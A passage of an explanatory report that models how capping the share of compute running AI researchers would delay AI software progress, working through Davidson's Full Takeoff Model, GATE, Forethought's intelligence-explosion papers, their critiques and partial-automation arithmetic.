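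The power law may also fail when the number of researchers is very large. Ho and Whitfill object that the equation puts no limit on how much research can run in parallel, so it implies that an enormous workforce would make enormous progress within minutes. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If half of a company's AI researchers were mostly waiting for earlier results, moving them to customer work would delay its research much less than the formula predicts.

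### Assumptions behind the delay factor

The formula (s₀/s₁)^λ is exact for the basic equation, but the equation leaves out much of how AI companies work. Five of its assumptions matter most for a cap.

- AI systems do all the research. While people still do part of it, a cap on AI labor removes only some of the research workforce. Halving the AI labor at the hypothetical company, which also has 60 human researchers, cuts the total from 260 to 160, and with λ = 1.40 progress at first slows by a factor of about 2.0 instead of 2.64. This sum treats an AI researcher and a person as interchangeable. If some tasks were beyond AI systems, AI labor would often have to wait for people, and the effect could be smaller still.
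- Research needs no compute for experiments. In the basic equation, AI researchers make discoveries just by thinking. Whitfill and Wu instead make research compute a separate input alongside labor. A cap that covers only the chips running AI researchers leaves the experiments in place, and might even free chips for more of them.
- The number of chips stays the same. Tadepalli keeps compute fixed because an intelligence explosion might be over before new factories could contribute to it. This is reasonable for 17 months but much less so for 45. If the company doubled its chips during the delay, half the old share would run as many AI researchers as before. A successful cap therefore gives hardware time to grow and shorten the delay. With λ = 1.40, cutting the share to a tenth would stretch the 17 months to about 36 years, and nobody should expect chips to stand still for that long.
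- Only one developer exists. The equation has a single level of efficiency, which the company raises by its own research. If competitors without a cap published their methods, or if their methods leaked, the capped company would advance faster than the formula allows. Competitors might also simply overtake it, and the cap would then delay the company without delaying the most advanced AI.
- Efficiency can rise forever. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI systems approach physical and computational limits. Ord likewise expects that growth would level off, perhaps after many orders of magnitude.

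An upper limit on efficiency changes the forecast of an explosion but not the delay factor. If progress slows as A nears a maximum, its speed is (sC)^λ multiplied by a different function of A, so the share still changes the speed by the same proportion at every step. A smaller share therefore delays arrival at any level below the maximum by the same factor as it would without the limit.

A minimum time for each turn of the loop would matter more. The basic equation lets every discovery improve the AI researchers immediately, and by the ninth doubling the company doubles its efficiency in about two weeks, far less time than a long training run takes. Ord shows that if each turn takes at least some fixed time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time. A cap on AI labor would slow the search for better methods without lengthening the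 training runs that put them to use. So if training takes up most of each turn, halving the research share would multiply the total time by less than 2.64. The late doublings would take longer than the table shows, with or without a cap.

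## How compute-centric models divide compute between research and other uses

The basic equation keeps both the number of chips and the research share constant. The Full Takeoff Model lets both grow together with the rest of the economy. Tom Davidson developed it for the 2023 report on takeoff speeds mentioned earlier, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Epoch AI wrote the code. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun the forecast.

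In this model, a cap on AI research labor corresponds to the input that limits the share of the world's compute running AI systems that do software research. Until AI can do all cognitive work, lowering that limit would slow takeoff much less than the basic equation suggests, because human researchers, experiments, chip design and the wider economy would all keep advancing AI.

### Effective compute and the gap

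Compute-centric models treat an AI system's abilities as depending on how much compute went into training it, and they count better algorithms as extra compute. Davidson multiplies the two to get *effective compute*. If algorithms in 2025 are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, one operation in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world at a given time:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

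Software research raises the first factor, hardware research raises the second, and a growing economy that puts more money into AI raises the third.

In Davidson's model, takeoff runs from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them, which Davidson calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and organizations could adapt their work to it within a year. Davidson's best guess is that the first level takes 10^32 effective operations and the second takes 10^36, or 10,000 times as many.

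The evidence for that guess is weak and conflicting. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap nearly 100,000 times. Studies of brain size and IQ in humans, extrapolated far beyond their data, suggest a gap of only 10 to 100 times. The Open Philanthropy summary gives a range from 10 times to 100 million times.

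If the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner. AI reaches the 20% level earlier, so it has more time to speed up the research that leads to the 100% level.

### Three sectors share one pool of compute

Davidson divides the world economy into software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each sector has an equation that turns capital, labor and effective compute into output, given how many tasks AI can do. The simulation then repeats four steps:

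1. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do.
2. The world divides its capital, labor and effective compute among the three sectors.
3. Software research raises algorithmic efficiency, hardware research raises operations per dollar, and the goods sector produces the world's income.
4. Part of that income buys more chips, which allow a larger training run in the next round.

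In the second step, the research sectors take growing fractions of every resource and the goods sector gets the rest, as Coefficient Giving's diagram shows. If a cap limited research compute, the excess would therefore go to producing goods and services, much as a real company might shift chips to serving its customers.

People and AI systems divide the tasks within each sector. In the simple version of the model, the amount of software research done in a year is:

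research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute used to run AI researchers, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI does. Research output depends only on L when f = 0 and only on C when f = 1. In the full version, tasks substitute for each other less easily, so the tasks left to people limit total output.

In hardware research, laboratory equipment and machines, rather than people or AI, do a fixed fraction of the tasks. In software research, chips running experiments do that fraction. Davidson makes the input to these experiments proportional to the available physical compute, regardless of the number of AI researchers, so a lower ceiling on AI researchers would not reduce that input.

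### How the shares grow

In Davidson's model, each share of the world's resources grows at a preset rate up to a preset limit, and nobody in the model chooses how to divide them. The rates change once, at "wake-up", when companies and governments realize how valuable AI could be. Davidson's best guess is that wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. In 2023, the figure was under 1%.

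| Input | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's compute running AI software researchers | | "Very rapid" | 10% or 20% |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest training run | | Doubles or triples each year | 10% |
| Human labor in software research | 20% a year | 25% a year | |
| Labor and capital in hardware research | 4% a year | 17% a year | 1% of world output |
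| World spending on compute | | 22% a year | 10% of world output |

(Percentages are continuous growth rates, so 25% compounds to 28% over a year.)

The numbers are rough, as two of the entries show. The share of compute that runs AI software researchers rises to about 10% in the full *Takeoff speeds report* but stops rising at about 20% in the summary. Davidson's growth rates for the training share range from about twofold to threefold a year.

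As of July 2022, the largest publicly known training run had used about 2 × 10^24 operations, while all the world's chips could perform between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^29 in a year. The training share was therefore between 0.001% and 0.01%, at least a thousand times below the 10% ceiling. Davidson expected it to be 10 to 100 times below the ceiling by 2030, as spending on training runs grew faster than chip production.

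The rates come from loose comparisons with other booms. For growth in world spending on compute, Davidson settled on 22% a year after looking at the growth of the chipmaker TSMC's revenue (14% to 29% a year), the growth of munitions output in wartime (20% to 45%) and the time needed to build a chip factory. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls such numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

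### What a cap would change

The first row of the table is the share of the world's compute that runs AI researchers, while the earlier example of a hypothetical company used the share of that company's compute. The two shares can differ a lot. If AI companies owned half of the world's compute and a law limited each of them to running AI researchers on 5% of its own, the world's share could not exceed 2.5%.

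Davidson's estimate of software progress just after AGI arrives shows how its speed depends on the share of compute used for AI research. Suppose a company trains the first AGI with 10^32 effective operations over four months, then uses 10% of the same chips to run AI researchers. If each needs 10^16 operations a second, the company can run about 100 million. Today, some 20,000 good researchers take about two years to double algorithmic efficiency, or 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that a doubling would be 100 times as hard by then, because researchers would already have made the easier discoveries, so it would take 4 million researcher-years. The 100 million AI researchers would need about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

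A cap of 1% on those chips would leave 10 million AI researchers, and the doubling would take about five months by the same arithmetic. This tenfold slowdown assumes λ = 1. Davidson's rough best guess for λ is two-thirds, at which a tenfold cut in researchers makes progress 4.6 times slower.

The same cut matters much less before AI can do all the research. When AI does a quarter of the tasks, the formula above raises AI labor to the power 0.25, so a tenfold cut lowers research input by 44%, compared with 90% when AI does all the tasks.

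The full version of the model supports the same conclusion. If AI automates half of all research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work done on each task. That gain requires only enough AI labor to match what people did before. Having far more AI workers than there were people could add at most another factor of four, by Davidson's best guess. A cap on the share of compute used for AI research would reduce that additional gain first, and would reduce the doubling only if it left too few AI workers to replace people on the automated tasks. With the model's best-guess inputs, only a very tight cap would do that. The world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time somebody trained the first one, so even 1% of its compute would be enough for 100 billion AI researchers.

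A cap that also covered training, such as the one AI Futures proposed in August 2026, would change the share of compute used in the largest training run. It would limit which tasks AI can do in every sector, as well as how many AI systems do research.

In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year after wake-up, not counting growth in the training share. If a larger training share covers one of the four orders of magnitude in the gap, the other three take about 7.5 years. If a cap kept the training share from rising, the whole gap would take 10 years.

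### The 2023 forecast

Davidson built the forecast up in stages, starting with a toy model (a deliberately simple one) that ignores AI's own contribution to research.

| Version | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy model, with human investment only | 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model, with human investment only | 12 |
| Full Takeoff Model, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, median | 3 |
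| The same simulations, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 |
| Simulations with a lower compute requirement for AGI, median | 1.7 |
| Davidson's own view, median | 3 |
| Davidson's own view, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.3 to 20 |

The full model gives a slower takeoff than the toy model when both leave out AI's contribution, because it includes more bottlenecks. The simulations give a faster takeoff than the best-guess run, partly because their typical gap is about 2,000 times instead of 10,000. They also allow for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a separate set of runs with a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

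The second and third rows put an upper bound on how much a cap on AI labor could slow takeoff before AGI. Takeoff lasts 12 years in the run without AI labor in software research, hardware research or the rest of the economy, and 5 years in the run with AI labor in all three. Banning AI labor from software research alone could therefore lengthen this takeoff by at most a factor of 2.4, and probably by less, because AI would still design chips and produce goods. The basic equation gives larger delay factors, 3 to 25 for a cut to one-tenth, because it begins after AI has taken over all research and no human researchers remain to keep progress going.

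After AGI, the full model behaves more like the basic equation. Davidson expected that, unless people deliberately slowed down, AI would go from AGI to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) in less than a year, mostly because of faster software progress. A cap on AI research labor would have its largest proportional effect during that period.

Parts of the 2023 forecast, whose median simulation reached full automation in 2043, are out of date. Davidson put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year, but OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Investors seem either to have started raising spending rapidly well before AI could automate 6% of tasks by the model's measure, which is when the model expects them to, or AI has already passed that threshold. Software has also improved faster than Davidson assumed.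 In the model, algorithmic efficiency initially doubles every two and a half years, compared with every 4.5 months in a recent estimate used by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Davidson wrote that a faster assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

To find out which inputs mattered most, Davidson moved each one from a cautious value to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The Open Philanthropy summary ranks the seven with the most influence on takeoff speed:

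1. The compute needed to train AGI.
2. The size of the gap.
3. The penalty for running research in parallel, which λ measures.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
6. How far the tasks left to people hold back research.
7. How much a longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

The shares of compute that go to research are not on the list, but this is a weak argument against a cap, because the test covered only the values Davidson thought plausible and a law could push a share far below them. The third entry matters more for a cap than its place on the list suggests, because it not only raises or lowers the forecast but also determines how much a given cut in AI labor slows research.

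Davidson first estimated the returns to software research (r) from image recognition, where algorithmic efficiency had grown by about 52% a year and research input by about 20%, a ratio of about 2.5. Davidson then halved this to 1.25 because researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and would get much less on something nobody has built before. The simulations use values of r from 0.8 to 5, which spans the threshold of 1.

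Returns also fall as software improves. Davidson assumes that each tenfold gain in efficiency reduces them by the same amount, until they reach zero at software's physical limit. If that limit were ten orders of magnitude away, returns that began at 1.25 would fall to 1 after a hundredfold gain. Software progress could then keep accelerating only with more chips.

### Feedback through hardware and output

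Limiting AI labor in software research does not stop two other feedback loops. In the hardware loop, AI systems help design better chips, which allow larger training runs and more AI systems, which then help design still better chips. In the economic loop, AI systems produce more goods and services, and the extra income buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) treats the sectors as an innovation network with feedback loops through hardware and the wider economy.

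By Davidson's 2023 estimates, the hardware loop is stronger than the software loop in the long run. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields roughly five doublings of operations per dollar, while each doubling of cumulative software research yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Equipment accounts for about 30% of hardware research, and AI can't replace it. This lowers the effective return on hardware research from 5 to 3.5, which is still far above the threshold of 1.

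The returns to software and hardware research also add together, because better software and better chips both multiply effective compute, and both kinds of research run on it. If software had returns of 0.6 and hardware had effective returns of 0.6, neither could speed itself up alone, but with combined returns of 1.2 they could speed each other up. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that such a joint acceleration is possible. A cap on software research that relied on low software returns to prevent an explosion could therefore fail if AI were also improving chips.

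Hardware improvements take effect more slowly, however, because factories have to make the new chips first. Davidson assumed that the world's stock of chips equals about two years of production. Suppose a new design doubles the speed of each chip. After a year of production, the world would have only a third more compute than if factories had kept making the old design.

Compute also grows without help from AI. In the early years after wake-up, world spending on compute grows by 22% a year and operations per dollar double about every three years, so total compute doubles in about 18 months. If a cap halved the share of compute that runs AI researchers, their number would return to its previous level about 18 months later.

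If a cap halves research's share of compute, growth in the number of chips makes up the loss in one doubling time, about 18 months. The cap still causes a delay, because research compute would have doubled in that time without it. If r is below 1, software progress depends on a growing supply of chips, and the capped world would end up one doubling time behind, or three years behind if the cap cut the share to a quarter. This resembles the example of the country that halved its research share, with compute in place of population. If r is above 1, the software loop keeps accelerating by itself, and the delay depends on how large the cut is and when it starts.

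The economic loop starts later than the other two. In the simple version of the model, once AI has automated about 25% of tasks, it speeds up software and hardware research more than rising human investment does. For world spending on compute, that point comes at about 45%. Davidson thought the 45% estimate was conservative because it is based on AI workers being spread evenly through the economy, while real companies would probably send many of them to expand chip factories.

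A cap on software research would strengthen the economic loop slightly by releasing compute to the goods sector. If a cap raised that sector's share of the world's compute from 70% to 85%, world output would rise by about 2% when AI does 20% of tasks and by about 10% when AI does all cognitive tasks. Output would rise less than compute because half of output depends on physical capital. The world would then buy more chips, but this gain would be small compared with the lost software research.

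### Investment as a choice in GATE

Davidson lists the fixed growth rates as a weakness of the Full Takeoff Model, because real companies invest when they expect to make money. In *GATE*, which Epoch AI published in 2025, investors look ahead instead. According to *Announcing GATE*, they foresee large returns from automating tasks, so they move resources from ordinary equipment and buildings into chip factories and data centers long before AI produces much. They don't do this all at once because sudden expansion is expensive. Even with modest returns to research, the world in the model usually builds enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. That result depends on the assumption that every task can eventually be automated.

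If investors look ahead, a cap could change how many chips are built as well as how they are used. Slower software progress would delay the profits from automation, which might make investors build less. It would also increase the hardware needed to reach any given level of capability, which might make them build more. Neither reaction can happen in the Full Takeoff Model, because spending on compute grows at a rate Davidson set.

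GATE has a different gap. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed it in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* and could not find any account of how it divides compute between experiments and training or inference. Greenblatt had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed some sections, so the objection may be wrong on details. But the omission is a large one. Greenblatt thought AI companies were using more compute for research than for training or for useful inference, and Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is consistent with this. A model without this split can't distinguish a cap on AI researchers from a cap on experiments.

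Greenblatt also doubted that GATE captures what happens when AI systems become faster or better at research than any person, and asked whether including inference compute changes its results. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff Greenblatt considered most likely. But Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at representing how the money AI earns pays for more chip factories, a feedback loop that a cap on software research does not affect.

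## How models of a software intelligence explosion treat the share

The Full Takeoff Model deals mainly with the years before AI can do all cognitive work. Two 2025 papers from Forethought, a research organization, start when AI systems have taken over all AI research, and assume that the number of chips stays fixed from then on. Neither paper has an input for the research share, but each fixes it indirectly by assuming how many AI researchers a company runs. Modeling a cap on the share therefore means assuming fewer AI researchers.

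The papers share an author but imply very different delays. Cutting the AI research workforce to a tenth makes progress ten times slower in the first paper, but only about twice as slow in the second, because the second paper's model accounts for duplicated work and for the experiments that research needs.

### A toy model of AI researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, begins with a company whose chips can run a single AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the company's algorithms, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last.

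| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months | Papers needed (explosion) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the fizzle, where r is below 1, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes longer. In the explosion, where r is above 1, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so it takes 75% as long, and the times add up to eight months.

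All the AI researchers in this company write papers, so the research share is 100%. If a rule moved half of a larger company's AI researchers to customer work, all the times in the table would double, so the explosion would take 16 months instead of eight.

Eth and Davidson then use more realistic numbers, supposing that software takes a month to double when full automation begins. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings improve software about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with a year of today's progress from software, hardware and spending combined, so progress can be fast even in a fizzle. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

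With half the workforce, the fizzle would bring less than a 16-fold improvement in the first year. This follows from the paper's simplifying assumption that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

Eth and Davidson are vague about how large the AI workforce would be. A company with enough compute to train a leading AI system in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same chips, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. They write that companies could direct "a large portion" of this labor to AI research, but they don't specify the share any further. They guess that the extra labor would shorten the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two.

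### The starting point of the second model

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, specifies the AI workforce more precisely. On the first day of the simulation, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labor as before.

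Three main parameters determine what happens next. A fourth, which Davidson and Houlden call less important, matters most for a cap.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research labor | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
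| Gain from more AI researchers working in parallel (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from interviews. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports how much faster five researchers at leading AI companies thought AI would advance with a workforce like this one. Their answers ranged from two to 20 times, with a geometric mean of five. Davidson and Houlden convert this to a tenfold speed-up of software by assuming that software accounts for half of AI progress. When the same researchers separately estimated each source of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the combined result was 28. The AI 2027 group's interviews led to an estimate of 21, and a simple formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eight, lower than the estimates of 10, 15, 21 and 28, because weaker AI systems would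 already have made some of the easier discoveries.

Their figure for returns to research is based on image recognition data, with a series of adjustments examined in the section on research returns. It differs from r as used so far because it includes only the contribution of labor, not that of experiments.

The most speculative input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A person learns from birth to adulthood using roughly 10^24 operations, by one estimate, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient, with a range from 100 to a million. They expect a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion from improving on human learning, for example through more data, better teaching material and algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints.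 The two gains combined amount to six to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as one year of progress.

### Running the simulation

The simulation counts software as having doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers. By this measure, Davidson and Houlden assume, software has recently doubled every three months. They divide that time by the initial speed-up to get the first doubling time. The program then repeats four steps, where R is the returns to research labor:

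1. Double the level of software.
2. Move the clock forward by the current doubling time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/R − 1)) to get the next one.
4. Reduce R by a fixed amount, chosen so that R reaches zero at the limits of software.

With the median inputs, the first doubling takes 11 days, and the next takes about 97% as long. Progress speeds up slightly for about 15 doublings. By then R has fallen below 1, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before.

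Software doubles four times a year at the recent pace and supplies half of all AI progress, so eight software doublings count as one year of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden ran the program many times, drawing inputs at random from their ranges.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
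| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were about three years apart. The model's forecast falls between more extreme ones. It assigns roughly a 20% chance to AI 2027's median scenario or something faster, while some skeptics expect software progress after full automation to end within one order of magnitude.

### Where a cap enters

Davidson and Houlden's equation extends the basic one by adding experiment compute, written E here:

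growth rate = constant × (L^α E^(1−α))^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent α is the weight of labor relative to experiments. The paper sets α at 0.5, λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25. Research labor L is proportional to A, with a constant that combines the number of chips with the share of them that runs AI researchers. The paper never varies this constant.

A footnote shows what share the model implies. Suppose a company runs its AI researchers on as much compute as it used to train them, about 10^21 operations a second, and each AI researcher needs 10^15, a common estimate for the human brain. The company can run the equivalent of a million people. That is 1,000 for each of its 1,000 human researchers, close to the assumed 900. The model therefore starts with a company that gives its AI researchers as much compute as a major training run uses.

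The paper's simple formula for the initial speed-up shows what happens if the company can use only a tenth of that compute:

speed-up = (AI systems per human researcher)^(αλ) × (thinking speed)^α

With 30 systems per human researcher, each running at 30 times human speed, the speed-up is 30^0.3 × 30^0.5, or 2.8 × 5.5, which is about 15. A company with a tenth of the compute could keep three systems per researcher at full speed, for a speed-up of 3^0.3 × 5.5, or 7.6, about half as much. It could instead keep all 30 systems and slow each one to three times human speed, but the speed-up would then be only 4.8, because fewer, faster systems duplicate less work.

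The last column of the table applies the same proportions to the model's median speed-up of eight.

| AI systems per human researcher | Speed-up from the formula | Speed-up starting from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (no cap) | 15 | 8 |
| 15 | 12 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Replacing each person with even one AI system would speed up research several-fold, because the system would think 30 times as fast. But if the true speed-up without a cap were at the low end of the range, a tenfold cut would bring software progress back to about today's pace.

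### Progress after the cap

The tenfold cut doubles the first doubling time, and the program calculates every later one from it, so the whole path takes twice as long. The general rule is the delay factor from the basic equation with p (which equals αλ) in place of λ:

delay factor = (s₀/s₁)^p

By this arithmetic, three years' worth of progress in the median run takes about seven months without a cap and about 15 months with a tenfold cut. After one year, the uncapped company has made about 4.4 years' worth of progress and the capped company about 2.4.

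By the published probabilities, slowing everything threefold would lower the chance of three years' progress in one year from 57% to 41%, because progress that would have taken four months would take a year. If p were 0.3 in every run, a threefold slowdown would require a 39-fold cut in AI research labor, leaving fewer than one AI system for each human researcher replaced. In this model, even a severe cap on AI researchers leaves a substantial chance of an explosion.

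Across the range that Davidson and Houlden give for p, a tenfold cut causes a delay of between 1.4 and four times. All of these figures assume that the cap doesn't affect experiments. If it also cut experiment compute tenfold, the same equation would give a fourfold delay at the median values.

Eth and Davidson suggest regulating the pace of progress directly. AI companies could commit not to push software progress above a set pace, such as five times the recent one, without first taking precautions. In the median run of the later model, a cap would achieve this by cutting AI research labor to about a fifth at the start. The cap would have to tighten to about a twelfth by the sixteenth doubling as progress accelerated, and could loosen again later. A fixed cap would be too strict at some times or too lax at others. Eth and Davidson also mention that people might deliberately keep growth at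 a constant percentage rate, which would require adjusting the cap in a similar way.

### Gradual automation

The main simulation starts abruptly, as though a company deployed a full workforce of AI researchers in one day. Davidson and Houlden also tested a gradual version, in which AI first adds 10% to the usual pace of software progress and its contribution rises to the full speed-up over five years, while compute doubles 12 times. This version starts with higher returns to research (a median of 1.7) and more distance to the limits (14 years), because it begins earlier, before AI has made the easy discoveries.

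The chance of at least three years of progress in one year is 59%, almost the same as before, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% in the comparison run to 32%. Davidson has since explained that the new starting values cause this rise. With the original values, gradual automation would make takeoff slower.

A cap works differently here because AI's contribution rises in proportion to the number of compute doublings. A tenfold cut removes 3.3 doublings, and each doubling takes five months. If the cap applies to the compute that runs AI researchers, it would delay AI's contribution by about 17 months, while human researchers continued as usual. Once compute stopped growing, the speed-up would settle at about 5.8 instead of eight, a slowdown of only 1.4 times. The earlier formula gives a slowdown of two for the same cut. The results differ because the two versions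 relate labor to speed differently, and the paper offers no evidence for choosing between them.

### Retraining from scratch

Eth and Davidson argue that long training runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because better algorithms can also shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company whose last training run took two months can finish the next one in about 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute.

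Davidson and Houlden account for retraining in their simulation with one rule. Whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training has to take half as long, and the company uses up one doubling of software to achieve that. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. The rule barely changes the results. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57%, against 56% in the comparison run without retraining, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19%, against 17%.

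By the same logic, retraining slightly weakens the effect of a cap. A company moving at half the pace can let each training run last twice as long, so it can use one more doubling of software to improve its models instead of shortening its runs. A doubling takes about three weeks at the capped pace, so this offsets little of the delay.

Ord doubts companies could keep shortening training indefinitely. He thinks a plausible explosion would first accelerate as machines replaced people, then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate once the loop could get no shorter. After that, a moderate cap might have little effect.

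### Guesses behind the inputs

In a public exchange with Davidson, one critic argued that the second paper looks far more rigorous than its evidence justifies. The paper runs a simulation with probability distributions, but about half the inputs to the initial speed-up come from five people's guesses, and the estimate of the distance to the limits of software has even less behind it. For instance, the paper says that better data could make learning three to 300 times as efficient. The critic asked why it couldn't be 3,000 or three million times, since known physical limits hardly restrict the answer. The critic feared that casual readers would mistake the formality for evidence.

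Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it looks at each input from several angles. The simulation shows the consequences of each assumption and lets others put in their own values. Davidson defended some of the evidence on limits, noting that ten orders of magnitude is a very large gain by historical standards and that returns to research could well fall below 1 along the way. But Davidson agreed that the uncertainty about the limits is wider than the paper's range, said that several figures were guesses by people with relevant expertise, and added warnings to the text. Rerunning the model with a much higher upper limit hardly changed the chance of three years' progress in one year, but it raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year by about ten percentage points.

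Davidson and Houlden had already called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned readers not to trust its exact numbers. They noted that it assumes smooth trends, so it can't represent a sudden breakthrough or a dead end, and that it doesn't describe how AI systems would improve software. They also noted that it leaves out growth in compute, which would make an explosion faster.

The treatment of training data is another weak point, as Davidson acknowledged when a reader raised it. Much recent progress came from training on more of the existing human-written text, and AI researchers can't find another supply as large as the internet. They would have to generate data themselves, which takes inference compute. A cap on the share of AI labor used for research would need to specify whether generating data counts, since a company could otherwise expand data generation while cutting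 the number of AI researchers.

Tadepalli questions whether a single number can describe progress. If it could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher on OpenAI's early GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Davidson and Houlden convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers, but Davidson has conceded that perhaps no number of ordinary people could match one much more capable researcher. Davidson hopes this error roughly cancels out the error of assuming that adding researchers always helps. If ability matters more than numbers, a company under a cap would lose less by running fewer but more capable AI researchers, and the formula would overstate the delay.

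As in the basic equation, the delay factor depends only on p, not on the returns to research or the distance to the limits. The value of p is the product of two assumed numbers. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 for λ, though they say they know of no good evidence about it, and they assume that labor and experiments contribute equally. With that equal weighting, a tenfold cut would slow progress by a factor of 1.6 if λ were 0.4 and by a factor of 3.2 if λ were 1.

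## Partial automation and the role of human researchers

The basic equation assumes that AI systems do all the research, so cutting the research share to a tenth can slow progress by a factor of 10 or even 25. At AI companies today, people still do much of the work, and they can continue when a cap reduces AI labor. In the simplest model of partial automation, the same cut would have slowed Anthropic's research by about 2% in March 2026 and by a factor of about 1.8 in August. The slowdown grows as AI takes over more tasks. If the tasks left to people limit progress on the rest, most of the slowdown appears only when AI can do nearly everything.

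### A cap when AI does a fraction of the tasks

The simple version of Davidson's model, in which AI does a fraction f of research tasks and people do the rest, has a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas. With the research share written out, research effort is:

R = H^(1−f) × (sCA)^f

H is the number of human researchers. Each 1% of extra AI labor (sCA) raises research effort by f%. Putting R in place of L in Jones's equation raises the research share to the power fλ instead of λ, so the delay factor becomes:

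delay factor = (s₀/s₁)^(fλ)

The formula holds over any stretch of progress in which f stays constant. The table gives the results for λ = 1.

| Fraction of tasks done by AI (f) | Share cut to one half | Share cut to one quarter | Share cut to one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The delay factor is uncertain because λ is uncertain. With f at 0.5, cutting the share of AI labor used for AI research to one tenth gives a delay factor of 1.8 if λ is 0.5 and 5.0 if λ is 1.4.

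A company can also hire people to make up for lost AI labor, but this gets harder as f rises. The hypothetical company with 60 researchers would need 107 to offset a tenfold cut in AI labor at f = 0.2, and 600 at f = 0.5. At f = 1, no number of people would help, because human labor drops out of the formula.

Anthropic's figures suggest how quickly f is rising. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. AI did 1% of the work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. These shares give the delays of 2% and 1.8 times if λ is 1. The true f may be higher, since AI also helps with tasks that people lead. Chan, Winter and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people several months.

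The part of takeoff that a cap delays most changes as f rises. The next table illustrates this with invented stages of progress, assuming a cut to one tenth and λ = 1.

| Fraction of tasks done by AI | Months without a cap | Months with a cap | Added months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 19 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 25 | 17 |
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 36 |
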